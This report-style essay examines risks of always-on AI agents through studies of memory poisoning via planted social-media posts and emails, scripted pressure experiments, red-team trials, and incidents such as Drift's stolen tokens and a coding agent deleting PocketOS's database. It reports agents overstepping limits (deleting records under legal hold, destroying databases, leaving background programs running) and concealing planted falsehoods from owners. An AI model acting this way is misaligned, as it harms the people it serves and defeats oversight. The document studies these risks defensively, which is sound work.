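### What a heartbeat brings in

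The best-known experiment on agents that wake by themselves barely involves permissions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary false information could reach an owner through OpenClaw's heartbeat. It used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, in which the heartbeat ran in the same conversation as the owner's chats, mostly out of sight.

The team built a private copy of Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, and planted posts on it. Some recommended a software version with a known security hole, some praised a risky financial product, and others cited papers that don't exist. The agent read a post during a heartbeat, and the owner then asked a related question. None of the posts contained hidden instructions.

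An agent with a "bold" personality was misled 61% of the time, the highest rate, when it read a moderator's post that every commenter agreed with. An agent with a "skeptical" personality was misled 17% of the time under the same conditions. Agreement among commenters mattered more than the poster's rank, which is a concern because an attacker can easily open several accounts. Letting the agent search the web helped little, partly because it often didn't check.

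In the next test the owner asked the agent to save its notes, closed the conversation and put the question in a new one. The team also repeated this with the false post hidden among 19 harmless ones. Without web search, the results were:

| What the owner asks | False post saved | Later answers misled | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
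| "Jot down anything interesting" | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| A polite request to save what it learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| A request to review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The often-quoted figures of 91% and 76% come from runs in which the owner made the most explicit request and the agent was sent to a single false post. They fall to 29% and 18% in a more realistic feed, and the agent saved nothing false when the owner made no request. OpenClaw could also save notes on its own when a conversation grew long, so an agent that runs for months might save false information without being asked, but these runs don't show whether it would.

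The agents in this experiment both woke without a person and kept memory, so it can't separate the effects of the two. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and met the post through a heartbeat. The experiment had no comparison in which the owner asked the agent to read the same post. The authors mainly blame the conversation that the heartbeat shared with the owner's chat. A scheduled job that opens a fresh session would keep the false post out of the owner's chat, even if it ran just as often.

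### The same email, with and without a user

In July 2026 several of the same researchers published the missing comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, sent agents an inbox in which one email was designed to plant a false fact or preference in their memory. Either a user asked the agent to go through the inbox or a timer started it, with the same memory and tools in both cases. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent stored the falsehood, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a later session. The 56 test cases came out as follows:

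| Model | Falsehood stored, user asks | Falsehood stored, timer | Full success, user asks | Full success, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 96% | 75% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 73% | 48% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 71% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98% | 95% | 21% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 96% | 77% | 91% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96% | 96% | 43% | 75% |

Averaged over the six models, the attack fully succeeded in 56% of runs started by a user and 81% of runs started by a timer. The agents stored the falsehood nearly as often either way (87% and 92%). The larger difference was in how often the agent gave the user no sign of the attack, which was 64% of user-started runs and 92% of timer-started runs. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much easier to fool when it ran unattended.

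This test comes closest to isolating the effect of an agent waking without a person. It suggests that an unattended run is worse mainly because nobody sees what the agent reports, and that the difference per email is a factor of about 1.4. That is far smaller than the 70-fold difference in exposure hours between the two email agents described at the start. However, the test does not cover how often the agent reads its mail, which the timer also sets.

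When the user also asked the agent to say what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate fell to between 2% and 23%, depending on the model and product. The agents still stored the falsehood in 34–95% of cases, so the request mostly made the attack visible. The researchers tried this only with a user present. A morning report might also reveal attacks on an agent that works at night, if the owner reads it.

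Li and colleagues isolate the effect of memory more fully. Some of their attacks try to insert a malicious instruction into a clean memory or settings file, while others start with the instruction already there and test whether the agent obeys it during a later task. In OpenClaw, averaged over four models, the first kind succeeded 66% of the time and the second 69%. In SeClaw, a similar agent built for security, the rates were 13% and 11%, but SeClaw completed only about half of its ordinary tasks, compared with about three-quarters for OpenClaw. These attacks don't depend on the agent running at night, so an agent that ran only at breakfast would also be exposed if it kept notes.

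### What a present user is worth

Lee and colleagues tested how much a witness changes an agent's behavior, which matters if unattended running does harm by removing the witness. They used three computer-administration tasks that an agent could not finish without breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. The safe course was to stop and report back.

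They first varied how hard the software pushed the agent to finish. The strong version told the agent not to stop until the work was done, and repeated the message up to six times if the agent tried to stop. This raised rule-breaking from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models, with the tools unchanged. In the three open models alone, it rose from 38.9% to 68.8%.

Then they kept the pressure on and added a scripted user to those three models' runs:

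| User | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| "I trust you. Keep going" | 65.3% |
| "Okay, continue" | 48.6% |
| Present but silent | 47.2% |
| Asks why the agent did what it just did | 41.7% |

Having a user who trusts the agent is statistically no better than having no user. Oddly, a silent user helps a good deal, even though the agent receives only a note that the user hasn't responded. The runs with a user also held the agent's first change to a file or database for sign-off, so some of the benefit may come from the pause itself, which software can impose when nobody is available.

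The example in the last section assumed that an owner's presence cuts unchecked actions from 50% to 20%, or by three-fifths. Lee and colleagues measured something different, but the most effective user they tested cut rule-breaking by only about two-fifths. In a slightly different set of three models, an instruction to note the basis for each decision also lowered rule-breaking, from 51% to 35% with no user present, while a questioning user lowered it to 25%.

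This experiment doesn't vary any of the four properties. It isolates supervision and the pressure to finish, which an always-on agent may or may not be under. Because all three tasks were impossible, the rates also don't measure how often an agent would break a rule in ordinary work.

### Two weeks of agents running day and night

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on separate virtual machines. The agents had their own email accounts, access to group chats and an unrestricted command line. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

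The researchers describe eleven cases. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and later the full text of nine. Another time, the same agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret remained in the online mailbox.

The study shows very little about the effect of running continuously, because it has no comparison group of agents that run only during a session. The timers were faulty and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so people started most of the actions. Even when told to act on their own, the agents mostly asked for detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that the failures they report can happen, and explicitly did not aim to estimate how often.

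The email leak happened during a conversation, and an agent with the same mailbox would presumably have leaked as readily at noon. Being always on did add some risk, because anyone in the chat could trigger the agent, while only its owner can open the breakfast agent. But an owner could remove that risk by restricting who can trigger the agent, without reducing the hours it runs.

Duration matters more in a case about wasted resources. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days because nobody had given them a reason to stop. The cost was small, since they used only about 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a short novel. In another attempt, an agent asked to watch a file started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. Closing the agent would not necessarily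 stop such programs. An agent limited to a session could also leave them running if it had the same command line, so limiting the session may not limit what the agent has started.

In one case, however, losing memory between conversations made an agent less safe. A researcher changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the researcher's account number had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicion, accepted the false identity, and deleted its own memory and settings files.

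### Longer sessions with the same permissions

A few newer studies lengthen the session without changing the agent's permissions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 scenarios twice, once with at most four exchanges between an attacker and the agent and once with at most ten. The model, its authority and the scoring stayed the same. The unsafe share rose most clearly for failures that build up over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

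If each exchange carried the same independent risk, 62.9% over four exchanges would imply about 92% over ten. The actual increase is smaller, perhaps because some conversations ended early or some scenarios would never fail. The attacker also got more tries in longer sessions, so the test measures the attacker's persistence as well as session length.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models began to break rules about what not to do as ordinary conversation accumulated, even without an attacker. They still followed a rule about what to do (start each message with a status label) nearly 100% of the time. One model, Gemma 4 31B, had almost no violations in 363 trials, so the decay isn't inevitable. An owner who sees the right label on every message could easily assume that the agent still respects its prohibitions.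 The experiment varied the amount of history in the model's context, which builds up when a heartbeat runs in one long conversation but not when a scheduled job runs in a fresh session.

Some failures also take a long time to appear. In *OpenART* (2026), which changes an agent's surroundings while it works, the first unsafe action came a median of 37 actions after the agent had read the altered material. The agent typically read the material 23% of the way through a run and took its first unsafe action at 64%. The AgentDojo runs in the approval experiment stopped after ten steps, so they would have missed most failures that take this long to appear.

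*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceed what their users authorized, and ran each task four times. Tasks in which agents exceeded their authorization at least once had the same problem in about 83–86% of runs. This suggests that a job repeated every night on similar material will either mostly stay within bounds or mostly exceed them. Watching the first few runs closely should then catch much of the trouble, until the material changes.

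All these studies measure length in exchanges, actions or text. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations miss what develops over weeks to months, such as drift in an agent's memory. *Springdrift* (2026) covers 23 days with a persistent agent, 19 of them in operation, but it calls its evidence limited and asks for tests that isolate each component. None of these experiments measures the effect of time itself, which would require giving two copies of an agent the same work and credentials, and running one for an hour a day and the other around the clock for several weeks.

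## In real incidents, was the trouble time, breadth of permission or lack of supervision?

Real incidents don't hold the model and the task fixed as an experiment can, but they involve real credentials and real damage. This section compares four cases to see which control would have prevented the harm. In August 2025, thieves used the tokens of Drift, a sales chat agent, to copy customer records. That December, a service at Amazon went down after engineers had the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. In September 2026, a researcher took over Muse, Meta's personal assistant, in a demonstration on his own devices.

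The Drift incident was mainly a failure of standing permission, although the breadth of that permission added to the damage. In the Kiro and PocketOS incidents, a person had started the agent, and the main problem was how much it was permitted to do. PocketOS also involved a standing token.

### Ten days with Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that talks to a business's potential customers. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records online, so it held tokens that gave it access to their accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Larsen, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that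 over 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", which could also be true for a company of its size.

Ten days is far longer than an access token often lasts, which is about an hour. A thief who copies only an access token has to finish before it expires, but one who also has the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens, just as the agent does. With one-hour tokens, ten days would take about 240 renewals, none of which involves the customer. Some services also require the program's own secret for renewal, but a thief who has broken into the vendor's systems may have that too. Others replace the refresh token at each use and cancel the permission if an old one is reused. This detects the theft only if the thief and the real agent both try to use the same refresh token.

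Larsen and colleagues don't say how long Drift's access tokens lasted or how the thief renewed them. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift, and Google told CyberScoop that the attacks then stopped.

The thief used the agent's tokens to access Salesforce directly, so the agent itself did nothing wrong and nobody had to trick it with a planted instruction. How long the agent ran therefore made no difference, as with the coding assistant that a developer opens twice a week.

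Ending each permission with its task works well against a thief who copies a token and leaves, but much less well against one who stays inside the system that receives the tokens. Suppose each customer's agent had needed Salesforce for two hours a day and had no valid token the rest of the time. A thief who copied all the tokens at one moment would have found about one in twelve still valid, or 58 out of 700, and those would soon have expired. But Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. A thief who kept that access for ten days could have collected new tokens as Drift received them.

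They also have to be very short, because a thief using automated queries could copy a lot of data in an hour. The attacker used a program to automate the theft at each organisation, and Google published some of the program's queries. These queries counted the records of each type, then requested details of users and up to 10,000 support cases at a time.

The breadth of permission also mattered. A sales chat agent has an obvious use for names and potential deals. It may also use support cases when existing customers ask it for help, but it probably doesn't need thousands of them at once. The thief searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Narrower permissions would have left the thief less to search, even if the tokens had lasted just as long.

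Drift's email connection offers a rough comparison. On 9 August the attacker used tokens from that connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift were within reach, and the attacker could not have opened any others at the same companies. The same thief had stolen tokens from the same vendor, but these covered single mailboxes, and the damage was much smaller. (Fewer customers may have used the email connection in the first place, so breadth can't take all the credit.)

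Another control is to restrict the network addresses from which tokens can be used, which involves neither time nor breadth of permission. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the attacker used, and 18 are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Drift's own servers would presumably have no reason to connect through Tor. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's known addresses, it would have refused these requests on the first day. An attacker who controlled Salesloft's servers could still have sent requests from there, but Salesloft might have noticed.

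Supervision was slow. Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August, 11 days after the first known theft. The attacker had deleted the query jobs to hide the activity, but Salesforce's logs remained intact, so the evidence was still available. Establishing the extent of the theft took longer. Salesloft at first said that customers who did not use Drift with Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed the email thefts and told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

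Revoking Drift's tokens did not revoke the passwords and keys the thief had found in the data. Customers had to find and replace those themselves, and any they missed would still work. McLellan said in late August that Mandiant had seen no further use of them in its current investigations. Still, a thief who gains a standing permission to read records can find credentials there that grant other standing permissions, each with its own expiry date or none.

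### An assistant that obeys whoever holds its token

Muse, a much more personal agent, needs access to a user's inbox, calendar, smart-home accounts and a payment card to work as Meta intends, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026). Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 and nine days later added a Mac version that can also read local files and messages if the user agrees.

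Meta had taken some care with credentials. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a design in which each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The tokens for connected services are stored outside the part of the machine where the agent runs. A supervising program called Sentinel approves each connector action and inserts the real token as the request leaves. Muse never holds the token, so an attacker who tricked it into revealing all the data it held would not get the token for the user's mailbox.

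Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, found a security flaw in the Mac app for Meta's AI assistant, Muse. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) explains that a hidden setting determined where Muse sent the user's dictation. Any program running under the user's login could change it so that Muse sent the recording and text of the next dictated request to an attacker, along with a token that signs in to the user's Muse account.

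With that token, Wardle could read the account's chat history and give the assistant orders. Since one Muse account can be signed in on several devices, the orders also worked on his iPhone. He had Muse report the phone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send.

He never needed the tokens that Sentinel guards, because an attacker who controls the account can ask Muse to use them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. Keeping credentials away from an agent protects them from theft, but not from misuse by someone who can give the agent orders.

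An attacker who went through the agent was still bound by the agent's limits. In Wardle's tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them by itself. The thief who took Drift's tokens used them directly on Salesforce, so no such limit applied.

Meta fixed the flaw and removed the setting from the app. *Meta Just Patched a Major Zero-Day Vulnerability in Its Muse AI Assistant* (Gil, 2026) reports that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs announced the fix shortly after midnight on 22 September, the day after Wardle published his demonstration. *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026) quotes Singleton's defence that the attack needed malicious code already running on the user's machine, so the practical risk was "quite low".

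Singleton is right about the precondition, and Wardle accepts it, though he adds that an attacker could trick a user into pasting in the necessary command. His main concern is how much worse Muse makes an infection. A Mac normally prevents one app from reading another's files or using the camera and microphone without permission, which limits what ordinary malware can reach. Malware that controls Muse can do everything the user has allowed Muse to do, and its orders appear to come from a normal, signed app. Both can be right, because Singleton is arguing about how often such an attack would happen and Wardle about how bad it would be.

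Ending Muse's permission with each session would have helped only partly. The attacker captures the token while the owner is dictating, so an assistant with permission only for that session would expose one too. If that token stopped working when the owner finished, the attacker could not use it overnight, but malware still on the Mac could capture another during the next dictation. Removing the setting ended that method of theft, but any token already copied would still need to be revoked.

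Other flaws followed that did not involve dictation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), Meta strengthened its safety warning after an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. In November, Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (2026) described a chain of flaws that an attacker could exploit with a single malicious web page. Standing access this broad makes many different flaws more serious, so we can learn little about the product as a whole from Singleton's estimate for one of them.

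An employer may not know what access there is to revoke. Muse shows its user a record of what it has done and plans to do, but Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security team. An employee can also paste in an API key, a long-lived secret that some services issue to programs. A security team that monitors only permissions granted through sign-in or consent pages won't see this access.

### Agents that a person had started

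In the other two cases, the agent itself did the damage. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and uses internally. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had Kiro make some changes in December, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon employees said this was at least the second recent disruption centred on one of the company's AI tools. A senior employee described the outages as small but "entirely foreseeable".

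Amazon denied most of this. It called the claim of a second disruption "entirely false" and attributed the first, a brief interruption, to "user error, not AI error". Amazon said a misconfigured role had given an employee broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the interruption affected one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

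In its full statement, Amazon doesn't give a duration to compare with the 13 hours or deny that Kiro made the change. The two sides mainly disagree about what to blame. Their accounts are compatible on the most useful point, since an agent could decide to delete an environment and succeed only because its user's role allowed it.

Amazon is right that a script or a tired engineer could have done the same damage with the same role. Two months earlier, a bug in its ordinary automation software had caused a more serious outage that lasted 15 hours. But a script deletes an environment only if someone wrote it to do so, whereas an agent chooses how to complete a task. An overly broad role can be harmless for years because the people who hold it never think of using the extra permissions, then become dangerous when an agent with that role starts looking for solutions.

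It is harder to tell whether anyone was supervising. Amazon stressed that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro not to ask. Approval would fit the experiment in which a trusting user was little better than no user at all, while a changed setting would mean that a check was missing. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. Adding a second person seems sensible in either case.

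If Kiro's permission had expired when its session ended, the outage would still have happened, because Kiro used the permission while the session was open. The outage would not have been shorter either, since most of the 13 hours was presumably spent restoring the service after the agent had done the damage. The time it takes to stop an agent can be very different from the time it takes to restore service.

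A coding agent at PocketOS was working on a routine task when it found a token that was unrelated to the task and had broad permissions. It used the token to delete the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS later recovered its data.

Ordinary supervision cannot stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Only a safeguard already in place could have prevented the harm, such as a check before the deletion or a token without permission to delete. Afterwards, recovery depended on whether a copy of the data survived. An owner who relies on backups therefore has to make sure that the agent's tokens, including any it might find, cannot delete the backups too.

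The PocketOS token was a problem because of how long it stayed valid, as well as how much it permitted. It worked even though the current task did not need it, so it was by definition a standing permission. Someone had presumably created it for another purpose and left it valid. If it had expired once that purpose was fulfilled, the agent could not have used it. Closing the agent at the end of each day would not have helped, because the token did not belong to the agent's session.

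Session-bounded agents in general have this weakness. Even if an agent's permissions end with the task, an agent that can read files can gain other permissions from credentials that people and programs have left in them. Someone who reviewed only the permissions the owner had granted the agent would probably have missed this token.

### The four cases compared

| | Drift | Kiro | PocketOS | Muse |
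|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the agent always on?** | Probably, but the thief bypassed it | No, engineers started it | No, it was on a routine task | Yes |
| **Did the permission stand?** | Yes | Probably, through the employee's role | Yes, in a token left from something else | Yes, through the account token |
| **How broad was it?** | Customer records at possibly over 700 organisations, and some mailboxes | Enough to delete a service's environment | Enough to delete the production database | Whatever the user had allowed, across linked devices |
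| **Was a person present?** | Nobody stopped the thief for 12 days | An engineer started the work; it is unclear who approved the deletion | Too little time for a person to react | The owner was dictating, unaware of the attack |
| **How long did the harm last?** | At least ten days of theft | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Nine seconds to delete, longer to recover | No known victims; Meta fixed the flaw within a day |
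| **Would ending permission with the session have prevented it?** | Much of it, unless the thief could keep collecting new tokens | No | No, but ending the stray token with its own task would have | Partly; malware could capture the next token |

Overly broad permission contributed to all four cases, or would have if the Muse attack had been real. Standing permission was clearly present in three and probably in Kiro's too, since a misconfigured role normally exists before and after any particular task. But the permission's duration contributed to the harm only at Drift, not in the Kiro and PocketOS cases. The Drift thief needed the tokens to keep working for days, while Kiro needed its permission only at the moment of deletion, so a role that expired later that day would still have allowed it.

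Issuing permission just in time might still have helped Kiro's user, because someone would have had to state what the task required and might have left out the right to delete an environment. The benefit would not have come from the permission's expiry. A system that asks for permission at each task often limits both how long the permission lasts and what it covers, so it is easy to credit the time limit with safety that comes from the narrower scope.

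Continuous running played little part in these four cases. None began because a timer or an incoming message woke an agent while its owner was asleep. It mattered indirectly at Drift and Muse, since an agent that works without its owner has to keep some access, and that access is valuable to a thief. But hand-picked cases can't show that unattended wake-ups are harmless, and in the experiments, agents started by a timer were more likely to hide an attack from their owners.

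### Why the incidents don't give a rate

We can't estimate how much riskier always-on agents are without the number of harmful events for each kind of agent and the number of hours or tasks over which they occurred, and neither number is public.

The incidents are hard to count because they become known haphazardly. The December outage reached the press in February, after employees talked to the Financial Times. Amazon says no customer asked about it, so without those employees, outsiders might never have heard of it or connected it with an agent. Wardle published his attack instead of reporting it to Meta first, but someone else might have reported the flaw privately or sold it.

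This selection also distorts comparisons between kinds of agent. People notice a deleted database at once, but they may never notice that an agent forwarded the wrong email at night. Even with a complete list, the total would depend on what counts as one incident. Drift could count as one incident at Salesloft or more than 700 at its customers, and Amazon and its employees disagree about whether its AI tools disrupted one service or two.

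The number of hours that agents spend running is no easier to estimate. Columbus cites an estimate of 2.5 million Muse downloads in its first 13 days. If every download meant an agent running around the clock, the total would be 60 million hours a day. If only a tenth of those users kept Muse and each ran it for half an hour a day, the total would be 125,000 hours a day. A single incident would give an hourly rate 480 times as high under the second assumption as under the first.

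Dividing the four cases by type doesn't show whether always-on agents are riskier unless we also know how much work each type does. Two cases involved agents that a person had started, and two involved agents that were probably or certainly always on. If started agents do 90% of all agent work, this even split would imply that always-on agents are nine times as risky per unit of work. If started agents do only 10%, it would imply that always-on agents are one-ninth as risky.

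Researchers could get a denominator by asking companies how broad their agents' permissions are and whether they have had an incident. But a correlation would not show that breadth caused the incidents. Suppose every agent has a 2% chance of an incident in a year, whatever its permissions. A company with 50 independent agents then has a 64% chance of at least one incident, compared with 18% for a company with ten. If companies with more agents also tend to grant broader permissions, breadth would correlate with incidents even though it had no effect on them.

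The link between broad permissions and incidents can also be misleading, because an incident can be what leads a company to discover that its permissions are too broad. Amazon described the employee's permissions as broader than "expected", so at least some people there learned of the problem from the outage. A month earlier, they might honestly have called their permissions narrow. Companies that haven't had an incident may have the same faults without knowing it, because they haven't looked as hard.

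How far such a survey can be trusted therefore depends on how it recruited respondents, whether they described their permissions before or after any incident, whether anyone checked their answers, and who paid for it. A company that sells access controls benefits from a finding that broad permissions are dangerous. The finding may still be true, and the PocketOS incident shows clearly how broad permissions can cause harm, but the company's interest is a reason not to treat a ratio from its survey as the amount of risk that narrower permissions would remove. A better study would follow similar agents doing the same work, randomly assign some of them narrower or shorter-lived permissions, and count near misses as well as disasters.

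## How does just-in-time access work, and how well does it suit agents?

Companies had trouble with standing permissions long before AI agents, because their administrators held them. Someone who maintains a company's databases can usually read, change or delete everything in them. Often a whole team shared one powerful account, and its password kept working after a member left. Companies developed a set of practices called privileged access management to control such accounts, and most proposals for controlling agents borrow from it.

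### How companies control their administrators

The oldest of these practices is to keep the password in a program called a vault instead of leaving it with a person. The vault gives the password to administrators who sign in under their own names, and regularly replaces it (rotation) so that any copies soon stop working. Some vaults open the connection themselves and never show the password to anyone. The administrator's work then passes through the vault, which can record the whole session. If someone deletes a table, the company can use the recording to find out who did it, though not to restore the table.

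With a vault alone, an administrator can still open the account when there is no work to do. Just-in-time access grants permission only for a particular task and a limited time. An administrator who has to repair a table, for example, files a request that names the database, gives a reason and asks for two hours. Once a colleague or an automatic rule approves it, the system gives her account the right to change that database, and removes that right two hours later. A company that does this for every person and program has zero standing privilege, meaning that none of them holds privileged permission between tasks. A thief who steals her password between tasks can use her account to request access, but can do little else with it.

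She can still request access, however. If a rule approves every request from her account, the thief only has to submit one. So companies often require a second proof of identity, or a colleague's approval, before they grant the most powerful rights.

The approval system can also break, possibly during an emergency that administrators need access to fix. Companies therefore keep a few emergency accounts, often called "break-glass" accounts, that bypass it. They lock the credentials away, set an alarm for any use and change the password afterwards. These accounts have the broadest standing permissions, which companies accept because they could otherwise be locked out of their own systems. It's hard to see why an agent should ever have access to one.

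An administrator might file a few access requests a week and know the reason for each, while an agent could make hundreds in a day. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing identity systems are designed for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) adds that an agent may update itself and act for many users at once. The practices for human administrators therefore need some changes to suit agents.

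### Official guidance so far

In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), but it has not finished guidance on agents. NIST developed the token guidelines with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

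NIST is still consulting on identity and authorization for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, NIST's NCCoE was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had yet to publish a draft project description. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts on the subject, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

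Companies can start without waiting for these standards. NIST expects standards will have to evolve for agents, but considers the essential ingredients available today. These include tightly scoped tokens that are "audience-restricted", meaning only one named service will accept them.

### One request, step by step

Consider the agent that watches a public status page all night and has to obtain a credential before it touches a server. One night it might go through these steps:

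1. At 3:10 a.m. the page shows that a company's checkout service is down. The agent contacts the service that issues credentials and presents a signed document identifying it as the company's night-watch agent.
2. It asks to restart one server, checkout-2. It does not ask for access to servers in general.
3. A program called a policy engine compares the request with the company's rules. It checks whether this agent may restart this server, whether the company's own monitoring also shows the server as down, and whether the agent has already restarted it twice tonight. Depending on the answers, it approves the request, refuses it or wakes an engineer.
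4. The issuer creates a credential that allows a restart of checkout-2, works nowhere else and lasts ten minutes.
5. The agent sends the restart command with this credential. A checkpoint in front of the server, called a policy enforcement point, verifies the signature, the expiry time and the match between the command and the credential.
6. The issuer and the checkpoint each log the request, the rule that allowed it and the result.
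7. At 3:20 the credential expires, without anyone having to remember to withdraw it.

The first step, authentication, establishes only who is asking. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from authorization, which determines whether a particular action is allowed. They argue that a system should make the authorization decision each time an agent calls a tool. Giving an agent one broad credential when it starts in effect makes all those decisions in advance.

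Expiry also compensates for a weakness in signed credentials. A checkpoint can quickly verify a signature without contacting the issuer, but it then can't detect whether the issuer has since revoked the credential. With a ten-minute life, a credential can be used for at most ten minutes after it is revoked. Gekker and colleagues observe that agents generally work more slowly than the programs that call each other automatically inside a large service, so a checkpoint could probably check with the issuer for revocation every time without an unacceptable delay.

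Most of the protection comes from the third step, which checks the company's own monitoring. Without it, the agent could use a valid, narrow and short-lived credential to restart a healthy server whenever it misread the status page.

### What the agent asks with

The agent needs some way to prove its identity before it has any credential, so even a system that issues only temporary permissions seems to need something permanent to start from. This is called the bootstrap problem. If the agent keeps a permanent secret for this purpose, a thief can copy it and make requests in the agent's name.

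The usual solution is for the platform to confirm the agent's identity. The machine that runs the agent can identify the program it started. A small service on that machine checks the program against a register, gives it a signed identity document that lasts perhaps an hour, and replaces the document before it expires. The machine proves its own identity with a key in a hardware chip or a statement from the cloud provider that runs it. A lasting secret therefore still exists, but the platform holds it, and a well-built platform prevents the agent from reading it.

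The Coalition for Secure AI proposes tying this identity more closely to what is running. Each agent would have a short-lived identity bound to claims that others can verify, such as the signature of its current code and model, and a system would recheck those claims whenever the agent performs a critical operation. This would detect an agent whose code someone had altered, but not one that had just read a malicious email, because instructions planted in an email change neither the code nor the model.

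Just-in-time access also doesn't keep out a thief who controls the agent's machine, because the platform will keep authenticating whatever runs there under the agent's name. The Drift thief seems to have had continuing access to the vendor's tokens, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Personal agents are harder to set up for just-in-time access. An agent on someone's laptop may have no cloud provider to confirm its identity, and a mail service may offer it only a refresh token. That token works somewhat like the lasting identity in a just-in-time system, but when the agent renews its access, the mail service typically checks only that the token is still valid, not what the access is for.

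### A lasting delegation that cannot act

Just-in-time access is awkward for recurring work because nobody may be awake to approve a request. An agent that watches a mailbox overnight would have to wait until morning or keep its standing permission.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a compromise called AgentBound, which gives an always-on agent two levels of permission. The owner signs a standing delegation, which names the agent and sets the most it may ever do, how often it runs, and a fixed expiry date. This delegation can't itself be used to access a mailbox or a server. At the start of each cycle, AgentBound uses it to create a task delegation, which has a narrower scope, expires soon and refers to the current version of the owner's rules.

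Suppose the mailbox watcher wakes every 30 minutes and each task delegation lasts five minutes. It has working permission for four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year instead of 8,760. If the owner decides on Tuesday that the agent should no longer answer a certain client, the agent will follow the new rule from its next cycle, without a fresh sign-in. The expiry date would also help with the permission to pay a supplier during a renovation, if the owner set it close to the end of the work.

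AgentBound also checks each action before it happens against the delegation, the owner's rules and a description from the website or service of what the action does, including whether it can be undone. Each of these can lead to permission, human review or refusal, and AgentBound applies the strictest result. In one example, the delegation permits an advertising agent to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require review, so the launch waits for a person's approval. That approval can't extend the agent's permissions beyond the delegation.

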